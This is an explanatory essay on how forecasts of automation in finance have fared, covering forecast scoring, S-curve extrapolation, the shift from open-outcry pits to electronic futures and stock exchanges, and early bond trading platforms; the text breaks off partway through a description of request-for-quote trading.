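# The track record of predictions about when automation would transform finance and trading

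## What counts as a forecast about automating finance, and how can it be scored?

Automation in finance means moving work from people to computers, such as matching a buyer with a seller, timing an order, choosing the shares for a fund, or telling a saver how much to hold in bonds. People have been predicting it for more than fifty years. In 1971 the economist Fischer Black asked whether a computer could run trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and whether its judgment could replace that of the specialist, the dealer who posted buying and selling prices for a given stock. Forty years later, Foucault writes in *Algorithmic Trading*, the answer was yes. In the meantime, bankers, consultants, software sellers and government statisticians had made forecasts on similar questions, with dates and figures, and many of those dates have passed. The forecasts are hard to check, mostly because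 they are often about different things.

### Who does what

An exchange is a market where people buy and sell securities (shares, bonds and similar claims). Many exchanges long ran on open outcry, with traders shouting prices and signalling by hand on a floor or in a pit. In electronic trading, buyers and sellers deal through computers instead of by voice. A computer can match buyers with sellers on its own by keeping a list of bids and offers and pairing those whose prices meet. Besides matching trades, American exchanges write rules for their members and discipline those who break them, according to *Market Participants*, a guide by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

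Brokers handle customers' trades for a fee, and the same firm may also trade with a customer from its own inventory. These firms and the banks are the "sell side", and the investors who place the orders are the "buy side". On a trading floor, the trader sends in an order, and a floor broker negotiates the price, makes the sale and reports back. A program can do most of this work. In algorithmic trading, it decides the timing, price or size of orders. In high-frequency trading, very fast programs make small profits on a very large number of trades. Faster execution doesn't help brokers find customers, which *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes as a large part of their work.

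Fund managers invest a pool of other people's money. The *Investment Fund Managers* entry in O*NET, a US database of occupations, scores their tasks by importance: managing the fund to maximize return scores 95, selecting investments 90, monitoring them 89, and selecting or directing trades 87. A computer can do a version of each. An index fund avoids selecting investments by holding whatever is in a published index, and a quant fund leaves selection mainly to statistical models. The remaining work includes explaining decisions and strategies in meetings with stakeholders, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as part of a portfolio manager's job.

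Financial advisers help individuals with investments, insurance, tax and retirement. A robo-advisor is an online service that uses an algorithm to build and maintain a client's portfolio, with little or no human advice. It leaves out much of the rest of an adviser's job, such as estate planning and, according to BLS's *Personal Financial Advisors*, establishing trust. The size of both fund managers and robo-advisors is usually measured by assets under management, the market value of the money they invest for clients.

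### Capability, adoption and displacement

There are three kinds of forecast for each of these jobs, illustrated here with invented examples. A capability forecast is about what a machine will be able to do, such as "By 1985 a computer will be able to make a market in any listed share." An adoption forecast is about how much of an activity machines will actually do, such as "By 2010 computers will match 80% of American share trades." A displacement forecast is about the effect on people's jobs, such as "By 2020 banks will employ half as many traders as in 2005." A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the date it names.

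A forecaster who correctly predicted that automation would reduce the number of traders would so far have been wrong to infer that their whole occupation would shrink. BLS reports that automated trading systems have reduced demand for securities traders, and that people can now make simple share purchases online without a broker. It still projects that the occupation that includes traders and brokers will grow from 514,500 jobs in 2024 to 531,600 in 2034. Both can be true because the occupation also includes investment bankers and the staff who sell accounts and loans to bank customers, and 54% of its jobs are in lending and related businesses, against 32% in securities firms.

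BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure by combining five outside measures. Three of the measures are theoretical, and none of those three considers AI later than mid-2023. Two of them rest on whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, which is close to a capability judgment. The remaining two measures draw on records of what people use AI systems for. BLS warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, an estimate of the probability of adoption, or an estimate of how many workers AI will replace, so press accounts that treat exposed jobs as doomed are assuming both adoption and replacement.

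### Scoring rules

A forecast has to specify an exact quantity, a population and a deadline before anyone can score it. Black's question had none of these, so it can't be scored, even if the doubt behind it has held up. The official job projections meet all three requirements. For example, BLS projects that the number of personal financial advisers in the United States will rise from 299,400 in 2025 to 303,500 in 2035. The occupation has its own code, so anyone will be able to check the result.

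Given those details, two numbers describe how the forecast did. One is the ratio of outcome to forecast at the deadline, so 0.5 means that half of what the forecaster predicted had happened. The other is how many years early or late the quantity reached the predicted level. Both are needed because forecasts with the same ratio at the deadline may come true two years later or never.

A score for a job displacement forecast has to state whether it measures the level of employment or the change, because headcounts move slowly and nearly every forecast looks good when scored on the level. If there are 330,000 advisers in 2035, the ratio of actual to projected employment will be 1.09, and the projection will look excellent. But the occupation will have added 30,600 jobs where BLS expected 4,100, a ratio of about 7.5.

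The starting figure can also change between editions. A year earlier, the official projection had the number of advisers growing 10%, from 326,000 in 2024 to 357,200 in 2034, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends*. The next edition started from a base 26,600 lower and projected growth of 1%. Whether the number of advisers fell or the estimate changed, anyone who scores a forecast from one edition against outcomes measured on a different basis will get a meaningless result.

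These numbers describe what would happen if certain assumptions held, and BLS does not call them forecasts. One assumption, set out in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, is that technology will progress in line with historical experience. Oregon's state projections follow the same method, which *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* describes as assuming that displacement takes longer than technologists expect. The official figures are therefore a useful comparison for bolder predictions but not a neutral one, because they already contain a view about the track record of automation forecasts.

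The last check, and the one most easily skipped, is that forecast and outcome count the same thing. The use of AI by British financial firms is a good test, because three figures are in circulation:

| Who asked | Whom they asked about | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, early 2025 | Firms in finance and real estate | 21% |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024 | Financial firms in the regulators' own survey | 75% |
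| Finastra, a software supplier, 2026 | Financial services firms | All but 1% |

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the first two and points to firm size: across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than double the rate of smaller ones. The third, reported in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*, is at least a year later and comes from a company that sells technology to financial firms. A forecast that half of financial firms would be using AI by 2025 would be wrong by the first count and right by the second.

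A firm can use AI without having a machine do the work, so the claim that AI supports decisions is much weaker than the claim that it replaces the people who make them. In the regulators' survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. IOSCO, the global body of securities regulators, also found in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) that firms were using AI to support decisions in trading, research and robo-advising.

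The same British survey shows how the rules apply to an implicit forecast. In 2022, 58% of firms reported using the technology and another 14% planned to, implying a forecast of 72%. By 2024 the figure was 75%, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Taken at face value, the ratio of actual to forecast adoption is 1.04, and the forecast was met early. But the 2022 survey's title referred to machine learning and the 2024 survey's to artificial intelligence, a broader term, and the two surveys may not have reached the same firms. The forecast was probably decent, but these differences make the ratio's second decimal place meaningless.

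### The S-shaped curve

Adoption forecasts usually start from a few years of growth and carry it forward. The standard picture is an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the supply of likely adopters runs out. Its simplest form is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + c·e^(−rt))

Here s(t) is the share of the activity that has moved to the new method after t years, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, r is the early growth rate, and c = K/s(0) − 1, where s(0) is the starting share.

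If a technology has 1% of its market and r = 0.5 a year, c is 19 with a ceiling of 20% and 79 with a ceiling of 80%. The shares are then as follows.

| Years from start | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 52.2% |

After three years the two technologies' market shares differ by half a percentage point, which an ordinary survey could easily miss. After ten years one is a niche product and the other has half the market. Early on, the term c·e^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so s(t) is roughly (K/c)·e^(rt). K/c is very nearly the starting share whatever K may be, so the ceiling K has almost no effect on early growth. It begins to affect the curve noticeably only near the midpoint, where the share is K/2 and growth stops accelerating. The midpoint comes after 5.9 years with the low ceiling and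 8.7 years with the high one.

A forecaster who assumed the high ceiling when the low one was true would have predicted a share of 52.2% for year ten. The outcome would be 17.7%, which gives a ratio of outcome to forecast of 0.34. The number of years late cannot be calculated, because the share will never reach 52%. A forecaster who made the opposite mistake would get a ratio of 2.9, and the share would reach the predicted 17.7% nearly four years early. Both forecasters would have had the same three years of data and read them correctly.

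Statisticians who have tested S-curves mostly agree that early data give poor forecasts. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that the curves often fit past data well but tend to predict the future poorly, unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that with data from the left side alone, the fitting may fail completely or give very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the curve are more useful than many at one end. A large review, *Forecasting* (2020), repeats the claim that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint. Modis (2007), who has fitted tens of thousands of S-curves, is more hopeful in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. With data covering about half the curve and an uncertainty of 10% on each point, Modis puts the error on the ceiling at plus or minus 20%, with 95% confidence.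 That estimate assumes the process is logistic, and most forecasters of a new technology have data on less than half the curve.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as they can, and Modis's own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, even after a correction for this. Van Den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), found that the estimated ceiling of a closely related curve is often near the latest data point. Across twelve innovations, a 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimate could be 20% too low.

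Extrapolating a growth rate errs in the opposite direction, and by much more. The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would turn a starting figure into a later one. In the low-ceiling example, it is 56% over the first three years. Extending that rate to year ten gives a share of 87%, while the true share is 17.7%. In the high-ceiling example, the same method gives 129% of the market.

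Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that growth does level off, but that a steep curve is not necessarily about to. The best guide to when it will is an understanding of the process behind the trend. For finance, that means asking who could switch to automated services and what would stop them. BLS's expectation that many consumers will keep relying on human advisers for complex advice is a claim about K, the ceiling on adoption, and the first few years of robo-advisor growth could neither confirm nor refute it.

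### Which forecasts get remembered

The forecasts we can find today are not a fair sample of what people believed. Someone who expected floor trading to last another thirty years had little reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, on forecasts of human-level AI, gives several reasons for this. People tend to state beliefs that they think others do not share. A change that looks near is more alarming than a distant one, so it gets more coverage. People who expect nothing to happen by a given date are often not recorded as having made a prediction. For instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. One data set recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and left out Kapor, who had committed just as firmly to the opposite answer.

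AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts' forecasts are biased because people tend to join a field when they are optimistic about it. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated that such biases together shift the median forecast of human-level AI by less than a decade. The same bias should affect forecasts about finance, but its size may differ because those forecasts usually have shorter horizons.

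Firms that sell trading software or robo-advice gain from forecasts that customers will soon need these products, so they publicize such forecasts. The forecasts may still be true, but the publicity affects which ones reach the newspapers, so a collection of quoted predictions will tend to look too bold even if forecasters as a group were not. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly scoring exercise, found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI's progress, and acknowledged that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

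The cases in the following sections have the same bias. They include only forecasts that were published before the deadline, gave a date and a figure or at least a definite event, and can be checked against a later record. Official projections and forecasts that something would not happen by a given date are judged by the same criteria as bold ones, though fewer of them turn up. The cases are not a random sample, so the share that missed is not an error rate for financial forecasters in general. The sections rely mostly on the size and direction of each miss, which do not depend on how the case was found.

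## Did exchanges go electronic when people said they would?

In his 1971 articles, Black argued that, with a handful of changes, the brokers, dealers and exchanges of the American stock market could be "embodied in a network of computers". He predicted that trading would cost far less, prices would be no less stable, and the market would be no less fair to small investors. His forecast of what computers could do came true quickly. By 1975, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had built a prototype exchange that applied the NYSE's rules on a time-shared computer. Adoption took decades, but Black had not said when it would happen, and neither did most of the people who later joined the debate on either side.

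### The predictions

The most stubborn doubts came from the futures exchanges. A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something, such as wheat, a government bond or a share index, on a set date at a price agreed now. Chicago traders dealt in futures by open outcry, standing in stepped pits that held hundreds of people. Leo Melamed, chair of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the "Merc"), criticized automation in a law review article, *The Mechanics of a Commodity Futures Exchange* (1977). *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history based mainly on interviews with the people involved, reports that Melamed then firmly believed open outcry was irreplaceable in futures. Pit traders had reasons for thinking so. They relied on things a screen doesn't show, such as people's faces, the noise of the crowd, and who was likely to panic or needed to fill an order.

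By 1990 opinion in Washington had shifted. In *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that the world was heading for round-the-clock electronic trading, and that better technology had always eventually overcome habit and cost. It also warned that no one could be sure of the costs, benefits and risks of a fully electronic market, and that policymakers had too little experience to impose one. Its chapter *The Operation of Futures Markets* judged that the two big Chicago exchanges were taking a calculated risk, since the after-hours systems they were building might eventually put their own trading pits out of business. The report gave no date for the move to electronic trading or the closure of the pits.

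Five years later the pits looked safe. The Merc's electronic system, Globex, had been running at night since 1992 and traded about 6,000 contracts a day, against more than 550,000 in the Merc's pits. Those figures come from Parikh and Lohse (1995), in *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading*, who also quote Dale Lorenzen, first vice-chairman of the rival Chicago Board of Trade: "I just don't think GLOBEX is ready to take the volume" of open outcry. Parikh and Lohse thought the trouble went deeper than computing power. In their view a screen that showed only prices and quantities left out the human contact that made a market liquid, meaning that people could trade large amounts without moving the price much. They also found Globex slow. An order took five to ten seconds to enter, while the average Merc trader made 60 trades an hour. (On those timings, entering 60 orders would take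 ten minutes at most, so this was a weaker objection than it looked.)

The last notable doubts came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in January 1998, in Sarkar and Tozzi's *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges*. They expected electronic volume to grow rapidly from about a fifth of the world total. But they thought the busiest contracts traded better in a pit, and that screens were unlikely to replace floor traders for large and complex orders "anytime soon".

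Exchanges had also recently spent money on new pits, which made sense only if they expected open outcry to last long enough to recover the cost. The Board of Trade spent $180 million, and the New York Mercantile Exchange spent $228 million.

### The exchanges with no floor to lose

While the Americans argued, others opened electronic exchanges. In *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading*, Gorham (2011), who had worked for both the Merc and the US futures regulator, traces the first to Bermuda, where INTEX began trading gold futures in October 1984 after repeated delays with its technology. The Chicago exchanges hinted to brokers that anyone who sent business to INTEX might lose a good booth on their floors. INTEX traded 142 contracts on its opening day and never exceeded that volume.

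The next attempt, in New Zealand, worked. Seven wool traders wanted a futures exchange but could not agree on which of their four cities should have it, so they made it electronic, and it opened in January 1985. Sweden's OM followed that June, Switzerland's SOFFEX in 1988 and Germany's Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in January 1990. Of the first ten electronic derivatives exchanges, eight succeeded, and all but the two Japanese ones were newly founded.

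Stock exchanges were older, and most of those that went electronic had to convert. Toronto had a computer matching orders in 1977, but only in shares that traded so rarely that floor traders did not mind, and the exchange took another 20 years to move all its trading to computers. The Cincinnati Stock Exchange, which had little business left to protect, switched completely in 1980, and no other stock exchange did until 1989. By 2007 there were 85 fully electronic stock exchanges. Conversions were most frequent from 1995 to 2001.

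Gorham's explanation is that the members of a traditional exchange owned it and earned their living as intermediaries in each trade. They welcomed machines that carried orders to the floor or prices away from it, but resisted machines that executed the trades themselves. The date when exchanges went electronic therefore depends heavily on which exchanges one counts. It was 1985 for a new futures exchange and roughly 1998 to 2004 for the largest futures exchanges in the world.

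### Globex and Aurora

Melamed dropped his opposition to electronic trading in 1986. He had just finished a science-fiction novel about a computer that ran five planets. As he watched runners carry paper orders to a pit, dropping some on the way, he wondered why one computer could not do the job. There was also a commercial reason to change. Chicago's pits were closed during the East Asian working day, and traders in East Asia could send their orders to the London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE), whose hours overlapped with theirs.

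The Merc agreed with the news company Reuters to build an electronic system, Globex, for trading at night. In October 1987 the members approved it by a large majority, on the condition that it never trade the same products as the pits while the pits were open. Members would also get 70% of the profits. Globex originally ran from six in the evening to six in the morning, so the condition kept it away from nearly all of the Merc's customers.

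There were many such customers. In fiscal year 1988, the Merc and the Board of Trade handled 218 million contracts, three-quarters of the American total, all by open outcry, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 1989). Globex opened in June 1992, nearly five years after the vote. In its early years it never reached 25,000 contracts a night and usually traded far fewer, and most of the early business was in the products of a French exchange that had joined the scheme. A former employee of a Japanese bank told MacKenzie that the bank's Globex terminals went mostly unused.

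Reuters in effect made its own forecast of adoption when it spent about $100 million on the system in return for $1 a trade. If each contract counts as a trade and there are 250 trading nights a year, 25,000 contracts a night would have earned Reuters $6.25 million a year. It would have needed 16 years to recover its money, ignoring interest. At the 6,000 contracts a day that Parikh and Lohse reported, it would have needed 67 years. In 1987 Reuters must have expected many times the volume it got.

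The Board of Trade took a different approach with Aurora, a project it announced in March 1989 with Apple, Texas Instruments and Tandem. Aurora drew a trading pit on the screen with an icon for each trader, and a user clicked on the person he or she wanted to deal with. Like a floor trader, an icon could be in only one pit at a time. Floor traders loved it, Gorham writes, but the international data links of the time could not carry the moving images, and the Board abandoned the project. In May 1990 the two exchanges agreed to merge their systems, but the Board withdrew in April 1994.

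Globex, by contrast, showed an anonymous list of bids and offers, and filled orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived. Melamed had wanted this design partly because groups of brokers in the pits were suspected of passing good business to their friends. Nobody seems to have predicted that filling the earliest order first would give fast computers an advantage over people at keyboards and lead firms to automate their trading, as some in Chicago had begun to do by the end of the 1990s.

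### Why traders stay where other traders are

The voting rule kept Globex small, but an electronic market without that rule would still have struggled. Someone selling a thousand contracts needs buyers and will go where most of them already are, and buyers likewise go where most of the sellers are. Trading in a given contract therefore tends to collect in one place, and if it starts to move, all of it moves. Economists call this tipping, and Pirrong (2005) describes it in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*.

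A small model, much simpler than the ones economists use, makes the delay easier to see. Let s be the screen's share of trading, so that the pit has 1 − s. A trade costs a fixed amount for fees and staff, F, plus a liquidity cost that is zero when everyone else is in the same place and λ when no one is:

cost in the pit = F_pit + λs

cost on the screen = F_screen + λ(1 − s)

Write D for the saving in fees and staff, F_pit − F_screen. The screen is cheaper overall when D is greater than λ(1 − 2s), which is the same as

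s > ½(1 − D/λ)

If λ = 10 and D = 3, the threshold is 35%. A screen with 30% of the trading is then 1 unit more expensive to trade on, even though its fees and staff cost less, so no trader who is free to choose will move to it. If D rises to 5, the threshold falls to 25%, and the same screen becomes 1 unit cheaper. Some traders move, and when its share reaches 60%, its advantage is 7 units.

In this model, a screen can be better in every technical respect for years and attract no trading. Then a modest cut in its fees, or a fall in λ because the whole market has grown, takes it over the threshold and all the trading moves to it. A forecaster would see its market share stay flat and then jump. In practice the shift is less abrupt, because real traders differ in what they pay and how large their orders are.

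Futures tie traders to an exchange more tightly than shares do. Each exchange clears its trades through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller until the contract ends. MacKenzie explains that contracts on exchanges with separate clearinghouses are not fully interchangeable. A trader who buys on one therefore cannot simply close the position by selling on the other.

### The German bond contract moves to Frankfurt

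The best test of these predictions is the futures contract on the Bund, the ten-year German government bond. LIFFE launched it in its London trading pit in September 1988, and it soon became LIFFE's most heavily traded contract. In November 1990 DTB began offering a nearly identical contract on screens. Gorham recalls that seasoned observers expected DTB to fail, as nearly every exchange had when it challenged another's established contract.

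*How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) follows the contest month by month. DTB's first days were very disappointing. In 1991 the large German banks that had founded DTB promised to post prices there, and its share rose to almost 20% by mid-July. It then reached about 30% and stayed there from 1992 to 1996. In the paper's model, the banks' commitment held up a share that was below the threshold.

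There was plenty of data from those years, and an S-curve would have fit it well, but the curve would have put the ceiling on DTB's share at roughly 30% when the true ceiling was 100%.

Most of the changes were outside the trading system itself. Until the mid-1990s most firms needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB. A European directive that came into force in January 1996 let firms across the European Union trade from home, and in February the American futures regulator allowed DTB to put terminals in the United States. In August 1997 DTB matched LIFFE's trading hours. In September both exchanges waived their fees. In January 1998 DTB brought in a new price list under which medium-sized and large traders paid nothing for an extra trade, and LIFFE did not respond until late March.

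| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% |
| End of 1997 | about half |
| June 1998 | under 18% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

Through 1997, LIFFE's share of Bund trading fell by about 1.1 percentage points a month, by Pirrong's figures. A forecaster extending that rate from the end of the year would have expected the share to reach zero around the end of 2001. From January to July 1998, it fell by 8 points a month.

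Scholars disagree about why DTB won. Pirrong puts most weight on cost. Labour and equipment on an automated exchange cost about a third as much as in a pit, and Pirrong estimates that a difference of around 3% in total trading costs was enough to move the market to DTB once the banks had built up its liquidity. Cantillon and Yin put more weight on access. Most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE, so DTB won largely by bringing in firms that used to trade through brokers or had not traded at all. Cantillon and Yin describe their estimates as preliminary, and the estimated effect of liquidity depends on how they set up the model.

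The gap between buying and selling prices in London fits the tipping story badly. If traders left because liquidity was falling, the gap should have widened as they left, but Pirrong found no marked widening until June 1998, when most of them had already gone. The effect of a trade on the price, which is a better measure for large orders, moved earlier. London was well ahead on it in mid-1997, the two markets were about level by November, and Frankfurt was clearly ahead by March. So liquidity probably did hold traders in London and then pull them to Frankfurt, but something else had to start the movement, and fees and access are both possible causes. In either case, electronic trading alone was not enough, since DTB had been fully electronic from its first day, more than eight years before it won.

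### The end of the pits

In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was about to lose to the Chicago Board of Trade in a contest for the right to offer futures on the Dow Jones share index. The Merc already had S&P 500 futures, but a single contract was worth around $500,000, too much for most private investors. Melamed's group proposed the E-Mini, an S&P 500 contract worth about $50,000 that would trade only on Globex, during the day. Opponents said this broke the promise of 1987, but the Merc's lawyer ruled that a smaller contract was a different contract. The E-Mini began trading on September 9, with nearly 8,000 contracts on the first day.

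The E-Mini could easily have struggled like the rest of Globex. To prevent that, the Merc built a stand with more than a hundred terminals overlooking the S&P 500 pit. After the Merc halved the large contract that October, five E-Minis were worth one large contract. If the two prices drifted apart, a trader at a terminal and a partner in the pit could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, and traders queued up to do it. This kept the screen price in line with the pit price, so people trading on the screen got much of the pit's liquidity without having to wait for others to move there first. The E-Mini soon began to overtake the pit contract.

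After trading in Bund futures left London, the Merc's members voted in January 1999 to let every contract trade on Globex at any hour. The Merc's largest pit had up to 2,000 people trading futures on Eurodollar interest rates (the rates on dollars held in banks abroad), and for five years hardly any of them switched to trading on a screen. Then in 2003 the Frankfurt exchange, now called Eurex, said it would start trading in the United States, and in February 2004 LIFFE, by then electronic, announced its own Eurodollar contract. The Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of its trading moved to Globex. Once the move began, it went faster and further than they had expected.

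The New York Mercantile Exchange was still opening new trading floors in 2005 and 2006, in Dublin and London. In February 2006 the Intercontinental Exchange listed an electronic copy of New York's main oil contract and took 30% of the market within a few months. New York then hurriedly arranged to use Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic trading system.

The formal closures came long afterwards. The Merc's parent company, CME Group, shut most of its futures pits in July 2015, when open outcry accounted for about 1% of its futures volume. It closed its remaining pits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 decided to keep most of them shut permanently, though it kept one open for Eurodollar options. A forecast of "the end of the pits" could therefore be exactly right or more than ten years off, depending on whether it meant the end of most floor trading or the closure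 of the floors themselves.

In MacKenzie's account, nearly every step the Merc took toward electronic trading followed an outside threat: London's trading hours in 1987, the Dow Jones licence in 1997, LIFFE's loss of Bund futures trading in 1998, and competition from Eurex and LIFFE in 2003 and 2004. Predicting when the Merc would go electronic would therefore have required predicting what its rivals would do.

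### American shares

The American stock market was electronic in one sense by 1971, when Nasdaq put dealers' prices for its shares on screens. Dealers still traded by telephone, which preserved their profit on the difference between buying and selling prices.

The NYSE had begun automating in the late 1960s because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Electronic Stock Market* puts it, the exchange had nearly choked on its paperwork. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* attributes what came next to the floor brokers, floor traders and specialists who owned and governed the exchange and favoured technology that left their own position alone. From 1984 a system called SuperDOT sent orders of up to 2,000 shares electronically to the specialist. Fifteen years later it handled 90% of the exchange's volume, but the orders still went to a specialist. A forecast from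 1984 that computers would "handle" 90% of NYSE trading by 1999 would have been right if it meant delivering orders, but badly wrong if it meant matching them.

In 1975 Congress passed a law telling the SEC to promote a national market linked by computers. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment still blamed some of the market's problems on reluctance to accept technology that threatened traditional roles. Cincinnati's share of trading reached about 5%, and pressure from New York helped to discourage imitators. In November 2002 the electronic broker Thomas Peterffy, who had once traded on the Cincinnati system, and a colleague sent the SEC a paper. The title of Peterffy and Battan (2002), *Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution of Orders?*, reflects how incomplete automation still was 31 years after Black. Peterffy's business stood to gain from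 automation, but the question was reasonable.

A set of SEC rules called Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005 and fully in effect in 2007, finally forced exchanges to automate faster. Its central rule stopped markets from filling an order at a worse price than another market was showing, but it protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately, not those that needed a person on the floor to respond. The NYSE had to offer automatic execution on a large scale, and its rivals could compete for any order by showing a better price.

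The effect on the NYSE was quick. According to a press report quoted by the economics blog Market Designer (2009), the exchange handled 36% of the trading in its own listed shares in November 2009, down from about 75% nearly four years earlier. Two electronic exchanges that were about five years old each handled about a tenth of all US share trading.

Still, the NYSE lost market share more slowly, at a little under one percentage point a month against LIFFE's eight, and its trading scattered among many venues, whereas Bund trading had moved to one. The linking rules probably explain the difference. If brokers must look for the best price everywhere, a buyer on a small exchange can still attract sellers from the large ones, so trading where everyone else does matters much less. In the model, this means λ is close to zero. A company's shares are also the same wherever one buys them, unlike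 futures with separate clearinghouses.

The NYSE replaced its specialists in 2008 with "designated market makers", who had fewer privileges and used much more software. In March 2020 it closed the floor for two months because of the pandemic and ran entirely on computers, which is probably as direct an answer as Black's question will get. Although the computers could do the whole job, the exchange then reopened the floor, and people were still working there in 2025.

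### Scores

Few of these forecasts specify an exact quantity, a population and a deadline, but they can still be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1971 | A network of computers could run the stock market | Cincinnati fully electronic in 1980 | Capability right within nine years; no date for adoption |
| Melamed, 1977 | Nothing can replace open outcry in futures | New Zealand opened in 1985; the Eurodollar pit emptied from 2004 | Wrong after 8 years elsewhere, 27 at the Merc |
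| Office of Technology Assessment, 1990 | Trading is going electronic, around the clock | Bund in 1998, Eurodollars from 2004 | Right direction; no date |
| Parikh and Lohse, 1995 | Screens need human contact to be liquid | Bund and E-Mini thrived without it | Wrong within three years |
| Lorenzen, by 1995 | Globex is not ready for pit volumes | The Merc replaced the original system in 1998 | Probably true when said |
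| Sarkar and Tozzi, January 1998 | Screens won't replace floor traders for large orders soon | LIFFE lost the Bund by July 1998; the Eurodollar pit lasted to 2004 | Wrong in six months for the Bund, right for six years in Chicago |
| LIFFE, 1998 | An electronic system by the second quarter of 1999 | System launched in 1998, pits replaced by 2000 | Roughly on time |

Of the forecasts here, only LIFFE's had a proper deadline, about a year away. It appeared in The Independent as a plan that LIFFE itself would carry out. LIFFE had just lost its biggest contract and no longer had much choice.

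From 1977 until about 2003, anyone deciding whether to buy a seat on the Merc would have done better to believe the sceptics, who expected the pits to still be there in five years, than to believe Black. But the sceptics misread the evidence. The gap between 6,000 contracts a day on Globex and 550,000 in the pits mostly reflected where traders already were, and a rule that shut Globex out of the working day, rather than what screens could do. Sarkar and Tozzi made a similar mistake when they took complaints that large trades on DTB cost more than small ones as evidence that busy contracts belonged in a pit. By March 1998, two months after their paper, Frankfurt did better than London on Pirrong's measure of how far a trade moves the price.

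## Why did bonds and currencies follow a different timetable from shares?

In 1977, the year Melamed defended the pits in print, the New York Stock Exchange began trading bonds through a computer. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Until then, trading a company's bonds on the exchange took nine manual steps and sometimes an hour of searching cabinet files for a match. The new Automated Bond System listed bids and offers, let firms use it remotely, and suggested matches. A match became binding only after a printed copy had gone round the bond room and the brokers had approved it, so Gorham's belief that this was the first fully electronic financial market is generous. *eCommerce in the Fixed-Income Markets* (Decker, Vieira and colleagues, 2002), a survey by the bond dealers' trade body, describes a later version that automatically matched orders by price and then by time in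 more than 2,000 bonds.

This was close to what Black had imagined for shares, but most bond trading never moved to it. According to the trade-press article *A bigger deal in platforms*, Sang Lee, an analyst at the consultancy Celent, estimated around the end of 2003 that only 5% of corporate bond trading was electronic. Investors and dealers did nearly all the rest by telephone. By then LIFFE's trading pits in London had been empty for about three years.

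### Why most bonds have no queue

A company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date, and a buyer who wants one of them may not accept another. Just over 11,000 different American corporate bonds traded on an average day in April 2026, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich (2026). The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* reports about 128,000 trades a day in 2025, so a bond that traded on a given day did so about a dozen times on average. In 2016, 30% of American investment-grade bonds (those of the safer borrowers) went a week without a trade, and in 2025 10% did, according to OECD figures in EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened* (2026).

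A matching computer can only pair a seller with a buyer who is already there. Suppose that buyers turn up at random at a rate of a per hour and each leaves a bid standing for w hours. On average aw bids are waiting, and the chance that a seller finds at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−aw)

With an eight-hour day and a five-day week, some invented cases come out like this.

| Security | Buyers | Each bid stands for | Chance that a buyer is waiting |
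|---|---|---|---|
| Busy share | 1,000 a day | One minute | 88% |
| Fairly active bond | 2 a day | One hour | 22% |
| Quiet bond | 1 a week | One hour | 2% |

Buyers of a rarely traded bond could leave their bids up all week, but anyone who heard bad news about the company before they did could then sell to them at the old price.

When a bond has no immediate buyer, a dealer buys it with its own money and holds it until one appears, which may take days. A matching program does the work of a broker, who finds someone to take the other side of a trade, but it doesn't take the other side itself as a dealer does. Traders stayed in the busiest pits, and later left them for electronic markets, because they wanted to trade where most others did. Most bonds have too few traders for the same thing to happen.

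### Request for quote

Before the platforms, an investor with a bond to sell rang several dealers in turn and compared their prices. Most electronic trading between investors and bond dealers copies that routine, under the name "request for quote":

1. The investor picks a bond on a platform and enters the amount.
2. The investor chooses a few dealers and sends them all the same request at once. In the usual version the dealers can see who is asking.
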